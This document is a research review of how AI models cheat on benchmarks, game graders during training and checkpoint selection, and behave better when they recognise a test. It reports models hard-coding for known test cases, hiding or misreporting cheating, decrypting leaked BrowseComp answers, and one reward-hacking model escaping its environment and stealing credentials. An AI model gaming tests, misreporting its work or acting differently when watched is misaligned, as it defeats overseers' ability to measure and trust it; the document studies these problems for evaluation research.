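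Benchmarks also differ in how much opportunity they give models to cheat. Gray Swan found the same cheating rate, 4.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. But peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. Earlier Anthropic models look well behaved in Thaman's tests, yet Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. He also cites a Cursor audit, which judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving a known solution.

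Pooling results from different studies can reverse the trend. Suppose one study tests two older models and leaves answer files in plain view. The weaker model cheats in 30% of runs and the stronger in 36%. A second study tests two newer, stronger models but hides its loopholes better, and they cheat in 4% and 8% of runs. Within each study, the stronger model cheats more. In a combined chart, cheating falls as models improve, but only because the newer models' loopholes were harder to find. Comparisons are much more reliable between models in the same study, on the same tasks and under the same rules.

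### Need, training and detection

One reason for capable models to cheat less is that they get stuck less often. Let a be the share of tasks that a model can solve honestly, and c the chance that it cheats when it can't. If it cheats only then,

cheating propensity = (1 − a) × c

Suppose two models each cheat on 50% of the tasks they can't solve (c = 50%). If the stronger model can solve 90% of a test and the weaker one 60%, the stronger model cheats on 5% of the tasks and the weaker one on 20%. If the stronger model then takes a harder test and can solve only 40% of it, it cheats on 30% of the tasks. Its c is still 50%, but there are more tasks it can't solve.

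More capable models may have less need to cheat, and cheating may move to harder tasks, through the same mechanism. A fixed benchmark shows cheating falling as models improve, while one that gets harder along with the models shows it moving to the harder tasks. Gabor and colleagues say that the decline in cheating among Anthropic's models may only mean that it has moved to harder problems.

There is good evidence that models cheat more on harder tasks. All 13 models Thaman tested used more exploits on the hard variants, where the median honest solution took 23 steps, up from 12. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five stages, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models hacked more as difficulty rose. But models also took shortcuts they probably didn't need on Thaman's standard tasks, so the formula is incomplete.

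How often models get stuck can't explain the differences between developers. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded almost equally often on Thaman's tasks, so they presumably got stuck about equally often, but Opus never used an exploit and o3 did so in 11.8% of runs. The exploit rates of DeepSeek's two models, which share a base but had different further training, differ even more. AISI also concludes that training substantially affects cheating. Some developers may train against cheating more effectively, or others' training may reward it more, but the rates alone don't show which.

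Comparisons between successive models from one developer are harder to interpret. When cheating falls from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the newer model may have met fewer tasks it couldn't do, or it may be less likely to cheat when stuck. To tell these apart, an evaluator could give each model tasks that it solves honestly about half the time. Both models would then get stuck about equally often, and any remaining difference would come from c, the likelihood of cheating when stuck. None of these comparisons matched difficulty to each model this way, so we can't infer from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on ordinary tasks how often it would cheat on METR's longest ones.

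A low cheating rate could also mean that evaluators are missing more of it. AISI found that models often failed to mention cheating in their written reasoning and, when asked afterwards, described it as wrong less than half the time. In Thaman's tests, models that showed their reasoning stated no justification for 28% of their exploits. A monitor that relied on reasoning alone would have missed these.

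A correct cheating flag can look like a grader error. When peralice skimmed runs that the graders had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its work made the graders seem buggy. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code in ways that changed what the solution did.

Missed cases can't explain all the differences between models, because Roth and colleagues recorded every use of their planted loopholes and models still differed widely. Their results show no decline in cheating among the more skilled players, whereas Gabor and colleagues, who used an AI judge, found one among Anthropic's models. We would expect this contrast if stronger models hid their cheating better. But it is weak evidence, because the studies also used different tasks and models, and the judge had worked well. On the sound problems, the judge, GPT-5, missed none of the cases that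 human reviewers confirmed, although there were only a dozen confirmed cases in all.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In one of peralice's experiments, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark.

METR wrote in June that it was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough for OpenAI and outside testers to see it. It said it might become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which pre-release testing doesn't provide.

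## Selecting checkpoints and programs during development

Developers sometimes compare versions of an AI model hundreds of times in one project, usually on the same tests, whereas a buyer might consult a leaderboard a few times a year. If choosing the top score favours gaming, the effect has many more chances to build up during development.

Gallego (2026) ran the cleanest experiment on this in *Gaming Without an Attacker*. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor. A loop kept each new version that beat the last, and Gallego then tested the final version on a case the loop had never used.

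### A loop that keeps the fastest program

The experiment covered 22 tasks. Ten were scientific calculations, such as simulating waves or molecules, which Gallego (2026), in *Metal-Sci*, had introduced earlier. The other twelve came from cryptography. For each task and model, the loop worked like this:

1. A correct but slow program starts as the current best.
2. The model receives the task description, the current best program and a report on the last attempt. It then writes a new version.
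3. The loop runs the new version on three known cases, such as three grid sizes, checks the answers and times it.
4. It scores the version. If the score is higher than the current best's, the new version takes its place.
5. The model receives the speeds and any errors, and the next round begins.

Most runs lasted about ten rounds. The score was

S = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)

where each f is the program's speed on one known case, as a share of the most the hardware could reach. A single wrong answer made the score zero. Only after the last round did Gallego run the surviving program on a fourth, unseen case, and the model never learned the result.

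Of the 65 runs, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the known cases. On the unseen case, 16 of those programs (30%) either gave wrong answers or failed to beat the original by 5%. The next table lists the reasons, with one example of each. The last two columns show the program's speed as a multiple of the original's.

| Why the program failed | Programs | Example | Known cases | Unseen case |
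|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was tuned only for the known cases | 9 | Opus 4.7, checking a sum | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Its code for other cases was wrong | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking table lookups | 36.5 | wrong answers |
| Its method suited only data like the known data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting points into groups | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| The hardware left no room for a speedup | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a number transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |

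In the first example, the program adds up products of several factors as part of a procedure for proving that a long sum is correct. Every known case had two factors, and the unseen one had three. In the fourth round, Opus wrote fast code for exactly two factors, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower code for everything else. The instructions had told it not to hard-code such values. It followed them literally, since its program read the number of factors at run time, but the program then used the fast code only if that number was two.

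Gallego counts the first two kinds of failure, 11 programs in all, as gaming. That seems right for most of them, since the task description asked for programs that work in general. The Gemini program that gave wrong answers is a more doubtful case. It had one wrong constant in code that never ran on the known cases, so the mistake didn't raise its score. The other program that gave wrong answers, written by Opus, fits the label better. It had versions for problems of size 8, 16 and 32 and sent every other size to the size-32 version, which failed at size 24.

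The three failures in the third row are overfitting. In one, a simulation of magnets, Opus made the smallest grid run faster and both larger grids about 4% slower. The overall score still rose by 13%, so the smallest grid must have run about 1.6 times as fast (1.13³/0.96²). The score formula rewards relative gains wherever they are easiest to get. The last row involved no gaming, and the original program already ran about as fast as the memory could supply data.

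Most of the nine programs tuned only for the known cases lost little speed on the unseen case. Seven ran at between 0.88 and 1.01 times the original speed, and the other two ran at 0.34 and 0.23 times. All nine gave correct answers, so a final check for correctness alone would have missed the slowdowns.

Some programs that gamed the task also passed the unseen test. Gallego had accidentally described the unseen case in the instructions for three tasks, and four of the winning programs contained code written specifically for it. In new runs, removing the leaked details eliminated this kind of code. The number of programs that passed hardly changed, at seven of nine with the leak and eight of nine without it. But on one task, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the leak and 0.68 times without it.

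An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, sorted the failures by cause, and Gallego reviewed its verdicts. A second AI auditor agreed on the exact cause in 15 of 21 cases and on whether a program had gamed the test in 18.

### Were the biggest speedups more often gamed?

Gallego's tables can be used to check whether the programs with the best scores gamed more than the others. In the next table, a program counts as tuned to specific cases if it falls under either of the first two kinds of failure or used the leaked details, and 15 programs do.

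| Winning programs | Number | Failed on the unseen case | Tuned to specific cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger half of measured speedups | 26 | 6 (23%) | 9 (35%) |
| Smaller half | 27 | 10 (37%) | 6 (22%) |
| Fastest program on each task | 21 | 7 (33%) | 4 (19%) |
| Other winners on the same tasks | 32 | 9 (28%) | 11 (34%) |

The top two rows mix different tasks, so a large speedup may only mean that the original program was very slow. The bottom two rows are closer to a leaderboard because they compare the three models on the same task. Neither comparison shows clear enrichment, since the differences are small enough to be chance and their direction depends on what is counted. On one task, the two fastest programs were practically tied at 10.7 and 10.6 times the original speed, and the second gave wrong answers on the unseen case. Counting the second program as the fastest would change the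 failures to 8 of 21 and 8 of 32.

High scores also reflected real improvement. On the unseen case, the median program in the larger half ran 4.1 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.16 times in the smaller half. In 11 of the 20 tasks with a clear winner, the fastest program on the known cases was also the fastest on the unseen case, compared with about 7 expected by chance. One of those 11 programs had used leaked details.

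Selection within a single run looks worse. For three runs, Gallego later tested each successive best program on the unseen case. Scores on the known and unseen cases moved together until the loop accepted a program tuned to the known cases. After that, the score on the known cases kept rising, while on the unseen case the program became slower than the original or gave wrong answers. The loop had replaced a more general program with a gamed one because it scored higher on the known cases. But Gallego chose these three runs as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

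The details also depend on luck. When Gallego repeated the run that had produced the two-factor shortcut, Opus found a different shortcut with nearly the same result on the unseen case (0.89). In a repeat of another run that had ended in gaming, Opus never beat the original program. Each of the main results comes from a single run, and all of them come from one type of chip.

### How reusing a test inflates scores

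A test becomes less informative each time its results guide the next attempt, even if the test-taker learns very little from each result. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows none of the answers submits 100 sets of random guesses and learns only whether each set scored above 50%. They reverse every answer in the sets that didn't, then combine all the sets by majority vote. Each set is now right about 51.3% of the time, and these small advantages add up, so the combined answers score about 60%. On new questions, they would still get 50%.

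Blum and Hardt (2015) described this kind of attack in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning contests. The attacker above received 100 *bits* of feedback, meaning answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about the scores. With 400 bits, the final score would be about 69%. Four times as much feedback roughly doubles the false gain, because the gain grows with √(k/N), where k is the number of bits and N is the number of test items.

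The square root comes from the winner's curse. With k bits of feedback there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and each can lead to a different final candidate. In the worst case, the developer has picked the luckiest of about 2ᵏ candidates. The highest of M scores is too high by at most about √(2 ln M) standard errors, which grows with √k when M = 2ᵏ. Since the standard error is proportional to 1/√N, the overestimate grows at most roughly as √(k/N).

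Gallego gives an exact version. If scores lie in a range of width B, then with a probability of at least 1 − β the final score is too high by no more than

B × √{[(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / 2N}

The limit holds whatever strategy the developer or model uses. For ten rounds with one bit each, three test cases and β = 5%, it is 1.33 times the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error within a tenth of the range would take about 530 test cases. The kernel loop used three test cases and gave the model detailed speeds, which amounted to about 1,920 bits over ten rounds, so the same guarantee would have required about 67,000 cases.

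Gallego also proved that the limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor if programs can recognise individual test cases and perform differently on each. With 48 test cases, six comparisons can be enough to add 3 points on a 100-point scale, and simulations gave about 14 points. The proofs are machine-checked.

This is the worst case, and the results for image classifiers were far from it. Researchers reused the ImageNet test for years, yet the models ranked in almost the same order on new photos. One likely reason is that a classifier's input is only a photo, whereas a kernel's input includes the size and type of its problem, so the kernel's author can easily write separate code for the cases on the test.

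Gaming is harder when the test cases are hard to guess. One cryptography task uses a number that public standards limit to a few values, so a model can prepare for all of them. If Gallego instead drew the problem size from about 100,000 possibilities, code written for a handful of sizes would almost never match. Gallego proved that hard-to-guess cases limit gaming by programs that name particular cases. A program can still be tuned to a broad range of sizes or to the typical pattern of the data.

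Limiting feedback also helps. Blum and Hardt proposed that a leaderboard reveal a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) addresses the same problem for scientists who repeatedly analyze one dataset. It proposes answering from the held-out data only when it noticeably disagrees with the data the scientists can already see, and adding some random noise. Both methods let people reuse a test many more times before its scores become unreliable.

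### Top entries in live competitions

*KernelBot* is an online platform where people compete to write the fastest kernels, often with help from AI agents. The competitions publish their scoring code, so entrants can look for ways to exploit it. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues added automatic checks to three of the competitions. Hacked entries fell from 3.45% of 141,800 submissions to 0.37% of the next 40,998.

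Those rates cover all submissions, so they don't show how many hacked entries reached the top. The lower rate could also partly mean that cheats had learned to avoid the checks. Even when the overall rate is low, the top entry could be a hack if one successful hack can beat every honest entry.

That happened in July 2026 in a competition run by GPU MODE, a community of kernel programmers. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, Twinkle, an AI agent, describes an entry it had helped its owner write. The entry took first place with a time of 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 for second place. The program had done the calculation before the timer started and only returned the stored answer when timed. After the entry was removed, the owner's remaining entry stood in 27th place, at 40 milliseconds.

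Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used kernel benchmark, recommends inspecting any high-scoring output, even after it passes all the automatic checks. It lists programs that do no work and pass because the correct answer is still in memory, and others that run their calculation where the timer doesn't measure it.

The lab also suggests comparing each measured time with the fastest the hardware could achieve. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion operations a second at the precision used, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. This check catches only impossible speeds, so a hack that makes a slow program look very fast, but within the hardware's limit, would pass and could still win.

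A direct test of whether hacking is more common among top entries would need the rate of hacking among those entries and among all entries in the same competition. None of these sources gives both rates, but they do give good reason to check the winner first.

AI agents now also do some of the selecting before a developer sees any results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents that search for ways to fix faults in other models. Anthropic already knew that its model Claude can cheat at such work by obtaining test answers or reporting only its best results. Its monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). When an agent hides its failures, the developer doesn't know how many attempts it made and so underestimates k.

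### Training against an imperfect score

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program scores a trick as highly as a real solution, training reinforces both. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Dr. Kernel* that this often happens when developers train models to write kernels, and they built checks for such tricks into their training system.

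If the score used to choose which checkpoint to release has the same flaws as the score used in training, the highest-scoring checkpoint may simply be the best at exploiting those flaws.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can trust such a score. They used a large "gold" model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, and then used these imitations to improve a chatbot's answers. As they optimised harder, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then often fell. Using imitations that were larger or trained on more judgements led to higher gold scores.

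They tried reinforcement learning and also *best-of-n*, in which the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n is pure selection, because the chatbot itself doesn't change. They measured how far it moved the chosen answers from the chatbot's usual ones with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two have the same distribution:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the share of all possible answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density among the chosen answers, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 3.6 for the best of 100, and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

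With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score from best-of-n was close to

d × (α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly the flaws in the score pull it back down. The peak is at d = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality would peak when the developer picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of a million would lose more than 60% of the gain.

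By this measure, picking the best of 20 checkpoints is mild selection, with a KL of about 2. But the measure assumes random draws from one distribution, and checkpoints are successive stages of a training run that may have been increasing gaming throughout, so choosing among even a few can make a large difference.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems and tracked them during training. The test program used for training was incomplete and had three known loopholes. The training score was the share of its tests that a solution passed. A complete set of tests, never used in training, measured true quality.

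In the main run, the training score rose to 0.86, while the true score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the solutions were hacks, meaning they passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of the complete ones. A developer who chose by training score would have picked a late checkpoint with about a quarter of the best checkpoint's true score.

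Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint finished solutions and asked whether they were correct, whether the flawed tests would accept them, and why. The model became good at spotting the loopholes about 40 training steps before it began to hack regularly. Some checkpoints hacked in under 5% of attempts but did well on these questions, while others hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but did poorly on them. Twenty steps later, the first group was hacking in 37% of attempts and the second in only 25%. A low hacking rate was therefore a poor guide to how often a checkpoint would hack after a little more training.

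### What training does to later checkpoints

The two DeepSeek models in Thaman's tests offer a comparison outside a laboratory set-up. DeepSeek trained both from the same base, V3 mostly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, with 95% intervals that are far apart (0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%).

R1-Zero's rate was also higher on all four families of tasks, but this adds little evidence, because V3's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% per family equal less than one exploit each at the stated sample sizes. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models' later training differed in more ways than the use of reinforcement learning. The comparison suggests that the kind of training matters a good deal, but it has no bearing on selection, because nobody chose R1-Zero over V3 for its score on a test with these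 loopholes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint they studied and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code and that the user or the developer wants the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse.

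They then measured how often each copy used the first style. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the *grader gap* would be 50 points. Copies that sided with the user or developer would produce a negative gap. Comparing the two copies distinguishes a model that follows the grader from one that has simply read a lot about one style.

The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the model's preference between other authorities stayed close to zero. A check of the method used an openly available model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The gap rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. Following the grader makes gaming more likely wherever the grader can be fooled, though the two aren't the same, since a grader can reward good work.

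In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew could be hacked. The model learned to hack them. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack.

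The trained model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers write that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem. They consider the run a plausible example of what could happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. The run is therefore strong evidence of what such training can cause, but weaker evidence about models whose developers do make that effort.

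### What choosing a checkpoint adds

These studies compare early checkpoints with late ones, or models with different training, so they mostly show the effects of training. None tests whether the highest-scoring checkpoint games more than the ones saved just before and after it. A hypothetical run of five checkpoints shows how much gaming can be added just by selecting the highest scorer.

| Checkpoint | Skill | Gain from gaming | Score |
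|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| 3 | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| 4 | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| 5 | 40 | 35 | 75 |

Training caused all the gaming here. A developer who picked a checkpoint at random would get 14 points of gaming on average, while one who picked the top scorer would get 35, so selecting by score adds 21 points. If the developer considered only the last two checkpoints, the average would be 30 and selecting by score would add just 5. A held-out test without the loophole would favour checkpoint 3, which games less than the average candidate. The same training run can produce a heavily gamed model or a mostly honest one, depending on which test the developer uses to choose.

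The run by Beigi and colleagues resembles this table. Choosing a late checkpoint over one from around step 100 would have added a great deal of hacking, but choosing the highest scorer among the last few checkpoints would probably have added little, because hacking had levelled off near 65% by then. How far this carries over to commercial models is uncertain, because they left the loopholes open on purpose and the model had hundreds of chances to learn them.

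A held-out test also can't undo what a model learned in training. At around step 180, when the model was hacking in 40% of its attempts, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of it to training on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%. A developer choosing by behaviour would have accepted that checkpoint. But the model could still explain how to exploit the flawed tests about as well as before, and when the researchers brought those tests back, it was hacking regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model.

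## Safety scores and models that recognise a test

A developer who releases the checkpoint that misbehaves least in safety tests may be choosing the one that is best at recognising them. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being watched, recognising a safety test is enough to raise its score. On a mathematics exam, it would still have to solve the problems.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate u when it doesn't recognise a test. It recognises a share r of the tests, and in those its rate of misconduct is lower by m. Then

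measured misconduct = u − r × m

The gain from gaming is r × m. Choosing by safety score can favour evaluation awareness only if models differ in how often they recognise tests, recognition changes what they do, and the change improves their score. All three conditions hold for the hypothetical models below.

| Model | Misconduct, test not recognised | Tests recognised | Misconduct, test recognised | Measured misconduct |
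|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 5% | 18.5% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| C | 12% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

B gets the best score, although C would misbehave least in real use, where there is no test to recognise. If recognising the test didn't change B's behaviour, B would score 20% and rank last.

Recognising a test can help badly behaved models most, because m can't be larger than u. A model that never misbehaves gains nothing by spotting a test, just as a model that can solve every problem gains nothing from leaked answers. This works against enrichment at the top of a safety ranking.

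### Which models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed transcripts to models and asked them whether each came from a test or real use. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the models' judgements correlated strongly with people's. The clues included test-specific terms, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) showed 500 of these conversations to 37 downloadable models with up to 32 billion weights. A model's score was how often it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 beat chance. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the score, while training a model to follow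 instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17.

The models told tests from real requests partly by their format. When Nayan and colleagues used a mix of casually worded tests and real requests written like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622. One version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified almost anything in benchmark format as a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) examined 15 models with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The signal separating tests from real use grew steadily with model size, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. But a model's answers don't always reveal this signal. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), probes could separate tests from real use in all six models, yet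 at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. For individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's reading and what the model wrote stayed below 0.19. Counting a model's remarks about being tested is therefore a poor way to measure r.

Awareness also changes during training, so it can differ between checkpoints. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that o3 mentioned being in an alignment test in 2% of its attempts at such tests at the start of one stretch of reinforcement learning and in 20.6% by the end. That stretch came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, studied a model whose makers publish its checkpoints. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same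 data roughly doubled how often the model mentioned a possible test. An earlier stage of training on preferred answers had sharply reduced such remarks.

Anthropic now looks for evaluation awareness with interpretability tools as well as in the text. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of audit transcripts in which a model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness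 to nearly the American level within months.

Newer models don't always show more awareness of being tested, though. The UK AISI found that an early version of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than the older Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from real use when asked.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

The most informative experiments change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this with o3 in 2025. In his November talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers removed this awareness and fell when they added it.

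Anthropic used *activation steering*, which strengthens or weakens a chosen pattern in a model's internal activity. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, patterns for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training. When Anthropic suppressed these patterns, the model's responses mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

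The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was similar. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing one awareness pattern led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Suppressing other patterns, or random ones, had much smaller effects. The random patterns served as a control, because any interference with a model's internal activity might make it behave worse.

Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested the method on a model they had trained to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) more often in tests than in real use, so they knew how it behaved in each setting. Suppressing its awareness of being tested made it write code in tests as it did in real use, even though they had found the pattern to suppress before that training. This is good evidence that steering can expose a difference in behaviour between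 tests and real use, at least for a simple habit.

The size of the effect in newer models is less clear. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 recognised tests much more than earlier models did, but that this had shown "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that the company gave almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

Even a strong effect adds little to a score if models rarely recognise the test. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, studied downloadable models. According to Bharadwaj and Kirk, the models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of responses, and in those responses they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even the upper figures raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point (0.06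 × 18), though awareness that the models don't mention could add more.

### When awareness makes scores worse

Other experiments tell a model that it is in a test, as peralice did with Claude Fable 5.2. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, Jonnalagadda (2026) told models that safety researchers would review their answers. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with several different descriptions of the situation.

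| Model | What the prompt added | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | This is part of a benchmark | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | This is part of a benchmark | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Safety researchers will review the answer | Refusals of harmful requests fell by 34 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Safety researchers will review the answer | Refusals rose by 22 points |
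| Average of 35 open models | A grader will assess the answer | Compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% |
| Average of 35 open models | This is a real situation | Compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% |

Being told about the review would have made Opus 4.7 look less safe, possibly because it treated the researchers' involvement as a sign that the answer would do no harm. The last two rows are also hard to explain simply, since the open models became slightly more cautious when told the situation was real than when told about a grader.

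A model's refusal rate seems to depend more on the purpose it attributes to a test than on whether it suspects one. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests that often made it mention tests, and collected 500 responses to each. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when its reasoning described the user as testing its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning described the user as testing its limits. The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, so test awareness inflated it by about 10 points on these requests if it caused the whole difference.

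To check the cause, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted such thoughts into reasoning that had contained none. A thought about testing the model's ability to refuse produced 21.9 points more refusal than one about following complex instructions. (One passage of the paper gives the shifts with their signs reversed, but its summary and discussion agree on this direction.)

Jonnalagadda cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found only limited effects from adding or removing sentences about tests in open models' reasoning. Removing them may have little effect partly because the model often produces the same kind of thought again. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before such a sentence, the model did so in 66% of cases.

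The best evidence against a general boost comes from real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

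In a further experiment, telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially raised the score, and telling it a wrong purpose substantially lowered the score. Choosing models by their scores on tests like these would favour models that correctly guess what the tester wants. A model that notices the test but guesses wrong would rank lower than it deserves.

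### Recognising BrowseComp

Recognising a test can also raise a model's capability score if it leads the model to the answers. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts online. Its makers encrypted the answers so that they wouldn't turn up in an ordinary search.

The Decoder describes how Claude Opus 4.6 got around the encryption on a benchmark's answers. The model began with a legitimate search, then inferred that the question might come from a test and worked through a list of known benchmarks. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, then identified BrowseComp. It found the encryption method and the password in public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. When its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, it found another copy and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

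This is specification gaming that required the model to recognise the test, but it barely changed the score. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Opus 4.6's best run, which used several agents. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks blocked, the model still solved 8, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The same check lowered Sonnet 4.6's score from 82.62% to 82.07%. Even these small corrections may overstate the effect of awareness, because a model can find a leaked answer by chance without suspecting a test.

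### Is awareness more common among the safest-looking models?

No published study seems to have measured whether models at the top of a safety ranking recognise tests more often than lower-ranked models, or whether choosing checkpoints by safety score increases their awareness of being tested. The closest evidence comes from comparisons that researchers made for other reasons.

With its awareness suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but still less than Sonnet 4.5. Its position among Anthropic's models therefore depended partly on whether it could recognise the tests. But Anthropic didn't suppress awareness in the other models, and doing so might have restored the original order.

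The two Fable models give a clearer comparison. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 points less than Fable 5.1 without the line about a benchmark and 46 points less with it, so a tester whose prompts revealed the test would have seen twice the improvement. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated less in both cases, so a buyer would have picked the better-behaved model using either result, but would have overestimated its advantage using the result with the line.

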